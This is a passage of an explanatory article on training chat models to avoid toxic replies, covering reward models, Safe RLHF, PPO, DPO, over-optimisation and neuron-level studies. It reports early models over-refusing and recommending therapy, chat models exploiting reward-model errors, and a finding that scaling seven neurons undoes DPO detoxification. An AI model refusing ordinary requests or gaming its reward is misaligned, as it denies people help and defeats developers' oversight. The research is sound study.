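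A model trained on a single score can still learn to refuse too much, because a flat "I can't answer that" scores well on nearly every provocation and is much easier to learn than being helpful. Some of Bai and colleagues' early chat models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers traced this partly to their decision to have workers pick the worse reply. They had hoped for a model that would explain its objection and try to change the user's mind, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", but their data contained few examples of that behavior.

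### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, one for safety and one for helpfulness, because a single model has to recognise a hostile prompt as well as judge the reply. It then needed a rule for combining them during training:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe reply, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the safety score was the reward.
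- In all other cases, the helpfulness score was the reward.

The request for a cruel joke would carry the tag, so being funny at the expense of old people would not raise the chat model's reward. A request for a soup recipe would not carry the tag, but if the model answered with a good recipe and an insult, the safety score would probably fall below 0.15 and replace the high score for the recipe.

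The second safeguard misses many unsafe replies. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe replies. An unsafe reply to an untagged prompt could therefore easily be rewarded for helpfulness alone. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe replies, but it would also override the helpfulness score for more harmless ones.

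Specialising also helped less than one might expect. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model predicted 64.5% of the choices and the helpfulness model predicted 62.8%. The gap was wider on the helpfulness comparisons, where the safety model predicted 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Each model was trained on some of the other's data, which probably explains part of the similarity in their accuracy. The main benefit of two scores may be that developers can see and adjust how much each one counts, which they can't do with a single merged score.

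### A limit on average harm

Meta's rule switches between the two scores, whereas *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses both for every reply. It trains the model to be as helpful as possible within a safety limit.

Crowdworkers followed the method of *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human judgements about safety. They first decided whether each reply was safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A worker could rank a cruel joke as more helpful and a refusal as more harmless, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to settle that conflict in a single ranking. The two qualities do seem to be distinct, since *BeaverTails* found no significant correlation between a reply's helpfulness score and its safety label.

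Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful replies. The first part of its loss is the comparison loss described above, with the more harmful reply in place of the preferred one. The second part is small when unsafe replies score above zero and safe ones score below.

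The second part gives the costs a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model's scores lack. Suppose two insulting replies are both labelled unsafe and have costs of 2.0 and 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a comparison loss of 0.20, and the safety labels add 0.13 and 0.47, for a total of 0.80. If the costs were −0.5 and −2.0, the gap and the comparison loss would be the same, but the labels would add 0.97 and 2.13, for a total of 3.30. Training therefore pushes the costs of both insults above zero, whereas the comparison loss alone would not distinguish between the two cases.

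Dai and colleagues ideally wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective as the average of *r* − λ(*c* − *d*), where *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost, *d* is the highest average cost allowed and λ is the weight on safety. During training, λ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once the model is safe enough, so that helpfulness counts for more again. Developers therefore don't have to guess a fixed weight in advance.

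When the limit applies to the average cost, many very safe replies can offset a very bad one. If 99 replies each have a cost of −1 and one vicious reply has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero. This is a serious weakness for toxicity, where a single reply can cause serious harm, though a stricter limit reduces it. The cost model also puts all 14 kinds of harm on one scale, so a lower average cost doesn't necessarily mean fewer insults.

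Dai and colleagues applied the method in three successive rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. The model soon learned to handle most of the published safety prompts, so from the second round the researchers wrote new attacks to keep the data informative. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. The researchers also report that the method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than adding the two scores with fixed weights.

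Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the separate labels for helpfulness and harm, but mostly changes how developers use them. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes replacing the moving weight with a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the two scores to models that handle images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than ordinary RLHF.

Other researchers have tried to address the weakness of constraining only the average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, requires the model to meet its safety condition with high statistical confidence, and RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs. A third method, SafeDPO, pursues the same goal with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the chat model's parameters unchanged and weighs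 reward against cost while the model generates a reply, so a developer could change the balance without retraining the model. All these methods still depend on the original labels, and a cost model that has learned to miss a certain kind of insult will miss it under any of these constraints.

### A toxicity classifier as the reward

Developers who care only about toxicity can skip comparisons and use a toxicity classifier as the reward. This is not quite RLHF in the usual sense, because the classifier is trained on human ratings of people's comments rather than preferences between a model's replies. The approach is attractive because many such ratings already exist, but the model is then trained to maximize a score that includes the classifier's errors.

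In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) first tried to reduce the bias of classifiers against text that mentions minorities. They trained a classifier on about 1.8 million comments that human raters had labelled for Jigsaw. They trained it on several labelling tasks at once to keep it from relying on the names of groups.

Faal and colleagues used this classifier to train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the RealToxicityPrompts sentences. For each prompt, they compared the scores of a randomly sampled continuation and the model's most likely continuation. A sample was therefore rewarded only if it was less toxic than the model's default. They report that this method outperformed earlier detoxification methods and also reduced toxicity when a prompt mentioned a gender, race or religion. Because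 the evidence comes from automatic measures and one very small model, it is better support for the reward design than for predictions about modern chat models.

Wu and colleagues used Perspective scores as the reward and tested whether it helps to score a text sentence by sentence. In the ordinary version, GPT-2 large finished its continuation and received a reward of 1 minus the Perspective score of the whole text. In the sentence-level version, Perspective scored the text after each sentence, and the reward for that sentence was the previous score minus the new one. Suppose the score is 0 at the start, 0.10 after one sentence, 0.70 after two and 0.65 after three. The sentences earn −0.10, −0.60 and +0.05, which shows that the second raised the score most. The ordinary version gives a single reward of 0.35 at the end.

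The table shows results on RealToxicityPrompts, with toxicity figures based on four continuations per prompt. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. GeDi, like DExperts, uses a second model to steer a language model's choice of words.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
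| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Rewarding the whole text lowered toxicity by about a third, and rewarding each sentence lowered it by well over half. Training also left the text much more fluent than steering did. The sentence rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, which differs from the ordinary reward only by a constant. Both rewards therefore rank finished texts the same way, and the further reduction in toxicity probably comes from showing the model where the toxicity was. Sentence rewards require more calls to the classifier for every text.

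Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test scores, and the continuations were at most 48 tokens long. The comparison between the two rewards is still informative, because training on either one could exploit Perspective's errors to the same extent. Ordinary RLHF gives an entire reply one score, so when a long answer contains one demeaning sentence, the score doesn't identify which sentence lowered it.

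### Whose judgement the score reflects

All these designs rely on human labels, and people's labels for toxicity vary with who they are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) describes two online studies in which participants of varied backgrounds and politics rated posts. More conservative participants, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A team with many such labellers could produce a reward model that fails to penalise racist remarks but penalises harmless replies in African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that the ratings of a popular toxicity detector reflected only certain beliefs and perspectives, so switching to a classifier does not avoid the problem.

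The loss function hides disagreement among labellers by averaging it. If a share *p* of labellers prefers one reply to another, the gap between the two replies' scores that minimises the average loss is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose nine labellers in ten prefer a witty reply to a bland one, while the tenth, who belongs to the group the joke mocks, finds it demeaning. The best-fitting gap is log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the witty reply. It would be the same if the tenth labeller had merely found the joke too long. The score doesn't record who objected or how strongly, and training then pushes the chat model towards the majority's choice.

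Developers can't always see where labellers disagree, even before averaging their judgements. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one labeller each, so nobody knows which judgements other labellers would have disputed.

Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers carefully. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked replies, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own answers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said for which cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. This screening probably selected people who were more attentive and who tended to share the researchers' view of what is offensive. A separate set of labellers who had not taken the test agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did, though, at 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT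 reflects the preferences of their labellers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the instructions.

Bai and colleagues took the opposite approach and selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing, without checking their choices. The researchers later agreed with the workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, although the researchers suspect this sample was unusually hard. In a survey of 115 of the general workers, who mostly did the red-teaming, 94 described themselves as white and 10 as Black. Any minority's view of what demeans it would have had little influence in such a pool.

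Ouyang and colleagues suggest labelling some comparisons several times to find the disputed ones, and giving more weight to labellers from a minority when a text disproportionately affects that group. The weighting would be easy to add to the loss by multiplying the terms for those labellers' comparisons by a larger number. Finding the labellers is harder, because they could not legally hire by demographic group. Someone would also have to decide which groups a given joke concerns.

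## Training the chat model against the reward score

A reward model only scores replies, so developers have to train the chat model with those scores to make toxic replies less likely. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with PPO. Meta relied mostly on rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring replies. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

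The same example illustrates all three methods. A user insults a chat model that has already gone through SFT. The model insults the user back 20% of the time and answers civilly the other 80%. The reward model scores the insulting reply −1 and the civil reply +1. A real model could write many other replies, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

### One PPO update

A single update goes as follows:

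1. The chat model receives a prompt and writes a reply, picking each token according to its current probabilities.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score.
3. The training program subtracts a KL penalty, which is a cost for moving away from the starting model. It compares the probability of each token under the current chat model with its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. A reply that has become more likely since training began loses some of its reward.
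4. Another model, the value model, predicts how much reward the chat model would usually get for this prompt. The program compares the actual reward with this prediction.
5. If the reply did better than predicted, the program adjusts the chat model's parameters to make the reply's tokens more likely. If it did worse, the program makes them less likely.

In the example, the value model would at first predict about 0.6, the average of the two scores weighted by how often each reply occurs. A civil answer scores 0.4 above this prediction, so training pushes its probability up slightly. An insult scores 1.6 below it, so training pushes its probability down four times as strongly.

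PPO also limits how far one batch of replies can move the model. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, set this limit at 0.2, so once a token's probability had moved by 20%, moving it further brought the model no gain. They ran 200 to 400 rounds of training with 512 replies each, so the reward model scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 replies without any labeller reading them. A round took about five and a half minutes for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, so the whole run lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

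Ouyang and colleagues ended each training episode after one reply. InstructGPT could therefore earn reward for a civil answer to an insult, but not for calming a hostile user over several turns. They also found that PPO made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in some of the original training on ordinary web text restored most of the lost ability without making labellers like the replies less.

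### What the KL penalty does

PPO maximises the average, over the chat model's replies, of

reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the one the reply had in the frozen starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the chat model's replies close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the chat model from giving the same few high-scoring replies to every prompt.

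Suppose β is 1 and training has so far reduced the insult's probability from 20% to 10%. The civil answer's probability has risen from 80% to 90%, so it loses log(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, and its adjusted reward is 0.88. Because the insult has become rarer, its logarithm, log(0.1/0.2), is −0.69, and subtracting this raises its adjusted reward from −1 to −0.31. The civil answer's adjusted reward is still much higher, so training continues to make the insult rarer. Once the two adjusted rewards are equal, shifting probability between the replies can no longer raise the average.

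That point is the ideal solution to the training problem, and it has an exact formula:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of old probability × exp(reward/β) over every possible reply to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, the insult gets 0.20 × e^−1, or 0.074, and the civil answer gets 0.80 × e^1, or 2.175, so the insult's new probability is 3.3%. At β = 0.5, the penalty is weaker and the insult's probability falls to 0.46%.

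The ideal solution keeps some insults because removing the last few would increase the penalty more than the reward. At β = 1, the average after the penalty is 0.60 if the model is left unchanged, 0.81 if the insult is kept at 3.3%, and 0.78 if it is removed completely. Complete removal gives the maximum reward, but the penalty is larger because the model has to move further.

The exponential is never zero, so every reply that the starting model could write keeps some probability, however low its score. The formula can therefore make toxic replies rarer but not impossible.

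In practice, the penalty is probably not the main reason toxic replies remain. Touvron and colleagues used a β of 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for their larger ones, with rewards rescaled to a standard spread. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 2 would multiply the odds of an insult by e^−200, which is effectively zero. But a few hundred rounds of training do not reach the ideal solution for every prompt, and even the ideal solution would reflect any errors in the reward scores.

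A low β also carries a risk, because a weaker penalty lets the model follow the reward more closely even where the reward is wrong. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives +1 to a witty, condescending insult and 0 to the plain civil answer. The formula would then raise the probability of the condescending reply from 20% to 40% at β = 1, and to 65% at β = 0.5.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used PPO to train GPT-2 large, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 fell from 52.0% to 4.4%. The text became slightly less fluent, with perplexity rising from 11.3 to 14.3. The reduction in toxicity is very large for a small model, though it was measured with Perspective, the same kind of classifier used as the reward.

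### Rejection sampling in Llama 2

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat and used only rejection sampling until the fourth. For each prompt, the latest model wrote several replies, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta kept the highest-scoring one. It then fine-tuned the model on these replies, as in SFT, except that the model had written the examples itself. For the last stage, Meta applied PPO to a model already fine-tuned with rejection sampling.

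In the example, if the model writes two replies, both are insults only 4% of the time, and if it writes four, all are insults 0.16% of the time. The top-ranked reply is therefore almost always civil, as long as the reward model ranks civil answers higher. If the reward model wrongly ranks a certain kind of insult first, that insult is selected whenever it appears, and with ten replies at least one appears 89% of the time.

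Touvron and colleagues say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many replies to each prompt, all from the model as it was at the start of the round. PPO draws one reply per prompt and updates the model after each batch, so later replies come from a model already changed by earlier ones. Meta repeated rejection sampling with each new version of the model, which narrowed the difference between the two methods.

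Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated the replies, and Meta fine-tuned its smaller chat models on the highest-scoring ones. This saved computation, but the smaller models were trained on replies they would not have generated.

Repeated selection can also make a model lose abilities. Meta trained its third version only on the best replies from the second, and the result was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best replies from all earlier versions solved the problem. The loss was unintended, so a developer who trains hard against toxicity needs to check unrelated abilities as well.

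Another limitation of fine-tuning on winners is that the model never trains on the losing replies, so an insult becomes less likely only because other replies become more likely. Abadal Lloret and colleagues train on the toxic replies too, using a method called ALT. They sort a model's outputs into five groups by toxicity, put a label from "very toxic" to "nontoxic" in front of each prompt, and fine-tune the model on all of them. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label, and the developers then ask it for "nontoxic" text. Like fine-tuning on winners, ALT uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

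### From the ideal solution to DPO

PPO requires a chat model, a frozen copy, a reward model and a value model, and the chat model has to write new replies throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found that developers could aim at the same ideal solution with much less machinery. They started from the formula for the new probability, took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward:

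reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log *Z*

If a chat model is the ideal solution for some reward, we can calculate that reward from the model's probabilities, except for the term with *Z*. Nobody can compute *Z*, because it is a sum over every reply the model could write. But a labeller's choice depends only on the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and the *Z* term cancels because it is the same for both.

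Rafailov and colleagues then put this expression for the reward into the comparison loss that developers use to train reward models. The result is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × log(new_preferred / old_preferred) − β × log(new_rejected / old_rejected))

Here "new" is the probability the model in training gives each reply, and "old" is the probability its frozen copy gives the same reply. Minimising this loss trains the chat model without a reward model.

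In the example, the two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. When the insult's probability has fallen to 3.3% at β = 1, the two logarithms are 0.19 and −1.81. Their difference is 2, which equals the gap between the rewards of +1 and −1. The loss is then 0.13. A gap of 2 corresponds to labellers preferring the civil answer 88% of the time. If they preferred it every time, a larger gap would always lower the loss, and the insult's probability would keep falling throughout training.

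Each step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in reward model training, mistakes produce the largest steps. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO doesn't require training a reward model or generating replies during training, and it needs little tuning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF.

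The main drawback of standard DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of pairs. PPO keeps producing new replies, so if the model drifts from open insults to sarcasm, the reward model can at least score the sarcasm. In DPO, sarcasm affects training only if it was already in the pairs. The DPO loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two replies, so it can fall while the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody has compared.

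The pairs may also come from a different model. DPO works best when the frozen copy is the model that wrote the replies, but developers often want to reuse public datasets. When that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their starting model on the preferred replies, which reduces the mismatch between the two models.

### Training on a model's own rewrites

DPO needs only pairs of better and worse replies, so a developer can try to produce the pairs without labellers. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had four openly available chat models correct their own toxic text and then trained each model on its corrections. The models were three versions of Meta's Llama 3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

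Each model first generated text freely from prompts in ToxiGen, the collection of mostly subtle statements about minorities. The researchers then had the same model pick out toxic expressions, and they listed the most frequent ones, usually 50. Next, the model generated more text while a program checked each new word against the list. When a listed word appeared, the model classified the sentence as toxic or not in context, and rewrote it if it was toxic. Each toxic sentence and its rewrite became a DPO pair, with the rewrite as the preferred text.

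Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and tested them on 4,000 others. They also trained the models on two existing datasets of toxic sentences and cleaner versions, one made by people and one by ChatGPT. The table gives the share of outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5.

| Model | No further training | Pairs made by people | Pairs made by ChatGPT | Own rewrites |
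|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

These rates are far higher than ordinary users would see, because ToxiGen prompts are largely demeaning statements for the model to continue. On this test, the models' own rewrites worked better than either existing dataset. This may be partly because the rewrites, unlike the other pairs, were based on ToxiGen prompts like those in the test. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall, and Qwen's rose from 60.5% to 63.2%. Perplexity went up for three of the four models, though Zhang and colleagues consider the text still fluent.

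Training on the rewrites made toxic outputs less common but hardly improved the worst ones. The most toxic output from each model scored between 0.94 and 0.97 before training and between 0.90 and 0.92 after. Toxic training examples do not explain these high scores, since Perspective rated at most 0.02% of the rewrites as toxic.

No labeller took part in making the pairs, and Zhang and colleagues describe the method as free of human intervention. But it mostly reuses earlier human work, because the models' ability to recognise toxicity depended on the instruction training they had already received. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on labelled ToxiGen sentences, the base version wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones, compared with about 1% for the instruction-trained version.

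### When a higher score means a worse reply

All these methods train the chat model towards replies that score well on the reward model or match the preferred replies in the comparisons. This helps at first, since a reward model is right more often than not. If training continues for too long, the chat model learns to produce replies that score well because of errors in the reward model, and people start to like its replies less. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

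Measuring overoptimization is expensive because people would have to keep judging the replies as training goes on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a chat model to score highly on one of the smaller reward models and tracked how its score from the 6-billion-parameter model changed.

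The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. Near the start, the first term dominates and the score rises with distance. Further out, the second term takes over. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

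Random errors alone cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the sum of a reply's true quality and an unrelated random error, and the two vary equally. Choosing replies with high scores then selects equally for quality and for lucky errors, so only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, but quality still rises. Since quality fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a less simple form or that another cause also contributes. One likely explanation is that training moves the chat model towards unusual replies on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

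At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with and without the widely used KL penalty. The penalty only made the model stop moving sooner, so a developer could have achieved the same effect by ending the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

Their true score measured general quality as judged by InstructGPT's labellers, so the experiment does not show at what point a model becomes more toxic. It does suggest that a steadily rising safety score is poor evidence that insults are steadily declining. A developer needs a second measure that is not used in training. Touvron and colleagues compared their reward scores with those of a more general reward model, trained on a range of public datasets, and saw no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. They suspect that updating the chat model in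 repeated rounds helped prevent this.

DPO has the same problem even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that DPO and similar methods also got worse when training moved the model too far from its starting point. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the rise and fall in quality as an established pattern for both approaches. With DPO, the errors are in the preference pairs and in what the model learns from them.

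### Why the last toxic replies are hard to train away

PPO can directly lower the probability of an insult only when the model writes one during training, and this happens less often as training succeeds. If a model gives one toxic reply in 10,000, a run of 200,000 replies will contain about 20. If it gives one in a million, the run will most likely contain none, but a service that gives a billion replies would still produce about a thousand toxic ones.

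The probability of an unseen insult can still fall indirectly. Training on similar insults may carry over to it, and since probabilities add up to 1, making civil replies more likely leaves less for everything else. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues argue in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that this indirect effect is too slow for rare failures. They also point out that DPO training may not carry over to bad replies that are missing from its preference pairs.

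A developer could simply make the penalty for very low scores harsher, but Zhao and colleagues note that this usually makes the model's average reply worse. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the bad replies. The second model learns to write replies in proportion to

probability under the chat model × exp(−*k* × reward)

where *k* is a positive constant. This resembles the formula for the ideal solution with the sign of the reward reversed. It favours replies that score badly but that the chat model might still plausibly give. The training program then lowers the probability of these replies in the chat model, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside to keep the average reply good. As the chat model improves, the second model has to look for whatever bad replies remain.

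Zhao and colleagues first tried this on DistilGPT2, a very small model, with the single prompt "This man is a" and at most two tokens of output. The output was so short that they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar term instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly, then almost stopped reducing it. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

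Later experiments used two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and 20,000 prompts, some of them hostile. A reply counted as bad if its score fell below a very low threshold. RePULSe gave a better balance between average reward and the probability of bad replies than PPO or RLOO did. RLOO is simpler than PPO because it compares each reply's reward with the average for other replies to the same prompt, so it needs no value model. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated strings of text, although this test covered only ten prompts.

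These results support the idea that rare failures need deliberate searching, but they are weaker evidence that RePULSe would work on a large commercial model. The second model takes about as much computation as ordinary training, so Zhao and colleagues gave the chat model half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. RePULSe still did well because strong KL penalties had brought training close to its end point. With weaker penalties, it did worse than ordinary training, which had twice as many updates. A starting model that already behaves well would also give the second model few bad replies to learn from.

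The main test also used the reward model's scores to identify bad replies, so both the search and the test would miss a polite insult that scored well. Zhao and colleagues add that a capable version of the second model would be dangerous if it leaked, because its purpose is to write harmful text.

### Which methods developers use in 2026

Both reinforcement learning and DPO are in use today, but the evidence does not show how much commercial developers use each. In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues called RLHF a dominant way to train models to avoid undesirable outputs and said DPO was gaining popularity. They cited a 2024 study for the claim about RLHF, not a survey of developers. Zhang and colleagues used DPO in their 2026 experiments, which fits that trend, but their research was on small open models.

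Developers can combine these methods. Meta used both rejection sampling and PPO in 2023, and a developer could also use DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Therefore, when a company says only that it trained a chat model with human feedback, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was ever scored on its own new replies or learned only from a fixed set of pairs.

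## What the training changes inside the model

Training on a reward score or on preference pairs makes toxic replies rarer. The training could remove a model's ability to write toxic text, or it could leave the ability in place and teach the model not to use it. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because the replies look the same. But if the ability remains, toxic replies can return when someone changes the model or finds an unusual prompt. Most of the direct evidence comes from DPO experiments on small open models, and it suggests that the ability remains.

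### Toxic directions in GPT-2

A language model passes text through a stack of layers that contain thousands of neurons, and each neuron calculates a number, its activation, from the model's current internal state. The activation sets how strongly the neuron pushes that state in one fixed direction, and the final state determines the probability of every possible next word. In GPT-2, each neuron adds

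*g*(*k* · *x*) × *v*

to the internal state, where *x* is the current state, *k* is the pattern the neuron responds to and *v* is the direction in which it pushes. The function *g* leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that promote toxic words in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. They first used about 560,000 labelled comments from Jigsaw to train a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final internal state, and it was right 94% of the time. The classifier amounts to a single direction, and the further a text's internal state lies along it, the more toxic the text is likely to be. They then searched the model's roughly 98,000 neurons for the 128 whose output vector *v* was closest to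 that direction. One of these neurons promoted swear words, another "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "shameful" and "coward".

Lee and colleagues tested whether these directions caused toxic output by subtracting them from the final state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245 when they removed the classifier's direction, and to 0.305 when they removed a single neuron's direction.

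They then trained GPT-2 with DPO. In each pair, the preferred text was GPT-2's normal continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the rejected text was a continuation it wrote while a steering method pushed it towards toxicity. No labeller compared the two. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score on the provocative prompts had fallen to 0.208, while perplexity had risen only from 21.7 to 23.3.

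The model's parameters had barely changed, and the toxic neurons still pushed in the same directions, but their activation had fallen. Tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the internal state *x* consistently away from the patterns that trigger the toxic neurons. Much of this shift came from neurons that were nearly inactive. Their activations are slightly negative rather than zero, so a small change in *v* nudges the state in the opposite direction, and thousands of these nudges add up. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widespread because of the KL penalty, which DPO builds into its loss.

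They also reversed the effect without retraining. They took the seven neurons closest to the toxic direction and multiplied each one's *k* by ten, which made them respond much more strongly. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the text was as fluent as before.

### A few neurons or many small changes

Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity mainly to lower activation of the toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They trained each model with DPO on the same pairs, then took the version from before DPO and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through those neurons, this change alone should have reproduced most of its effect.

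The table shows average toxicity on the provocative prompts, this time scored with Detoxify. The last column gives the share of DPO's reduction that the researchers reproduced by changing only the 256 toxic neurons.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Share due to toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, 355M | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
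| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |

Most of the reduction came from small changes across the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the internal state away from the toxic direction, while the rest moved it slightly towards toxicity. DPO tended to make neurons that promote toxicity less active and those that counter it more active. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful changes into the models as they were before DPO, toxicity fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Gemma and Llama.

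These results also change how to interpret the seven-neuron reversal. Multiplying a neuron's *k* by ten can make it far more active than it was before DPO, so the reversal shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked mainly by making them less active.

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, lowering those that promote toxicity and raising those that counter it. In Llama 3.1 this reduced toxicity to 0.241, the same as DPO, but it damaged the text more. A measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

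These are the best figures here on whether the GPT-2 findings apply to larger models. The role of the toxic neurons varies a lot, and not simply with size, since they matter much more in Mistral than in the smaller Gemma. But DPO barely changed the directions in which neurons push in any of the four models, and Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks what the model learned earlier. They expect RLHF to work similarly, because it also penalises large departures from the starting model, but they did not test this. The general pattern may well hold for commercial chat models, but these are much larger and go through several kinds of training, so a map of toxic neurons from GPT-2 would be of little use for them.

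The analysis also treats toxicity as one direction, although the model may represent a threat and a sexist joke very differently. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pushed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two safety-trained models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2-Chat and Google's Gemma, word by word with their base models. The researchers used 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply complied.

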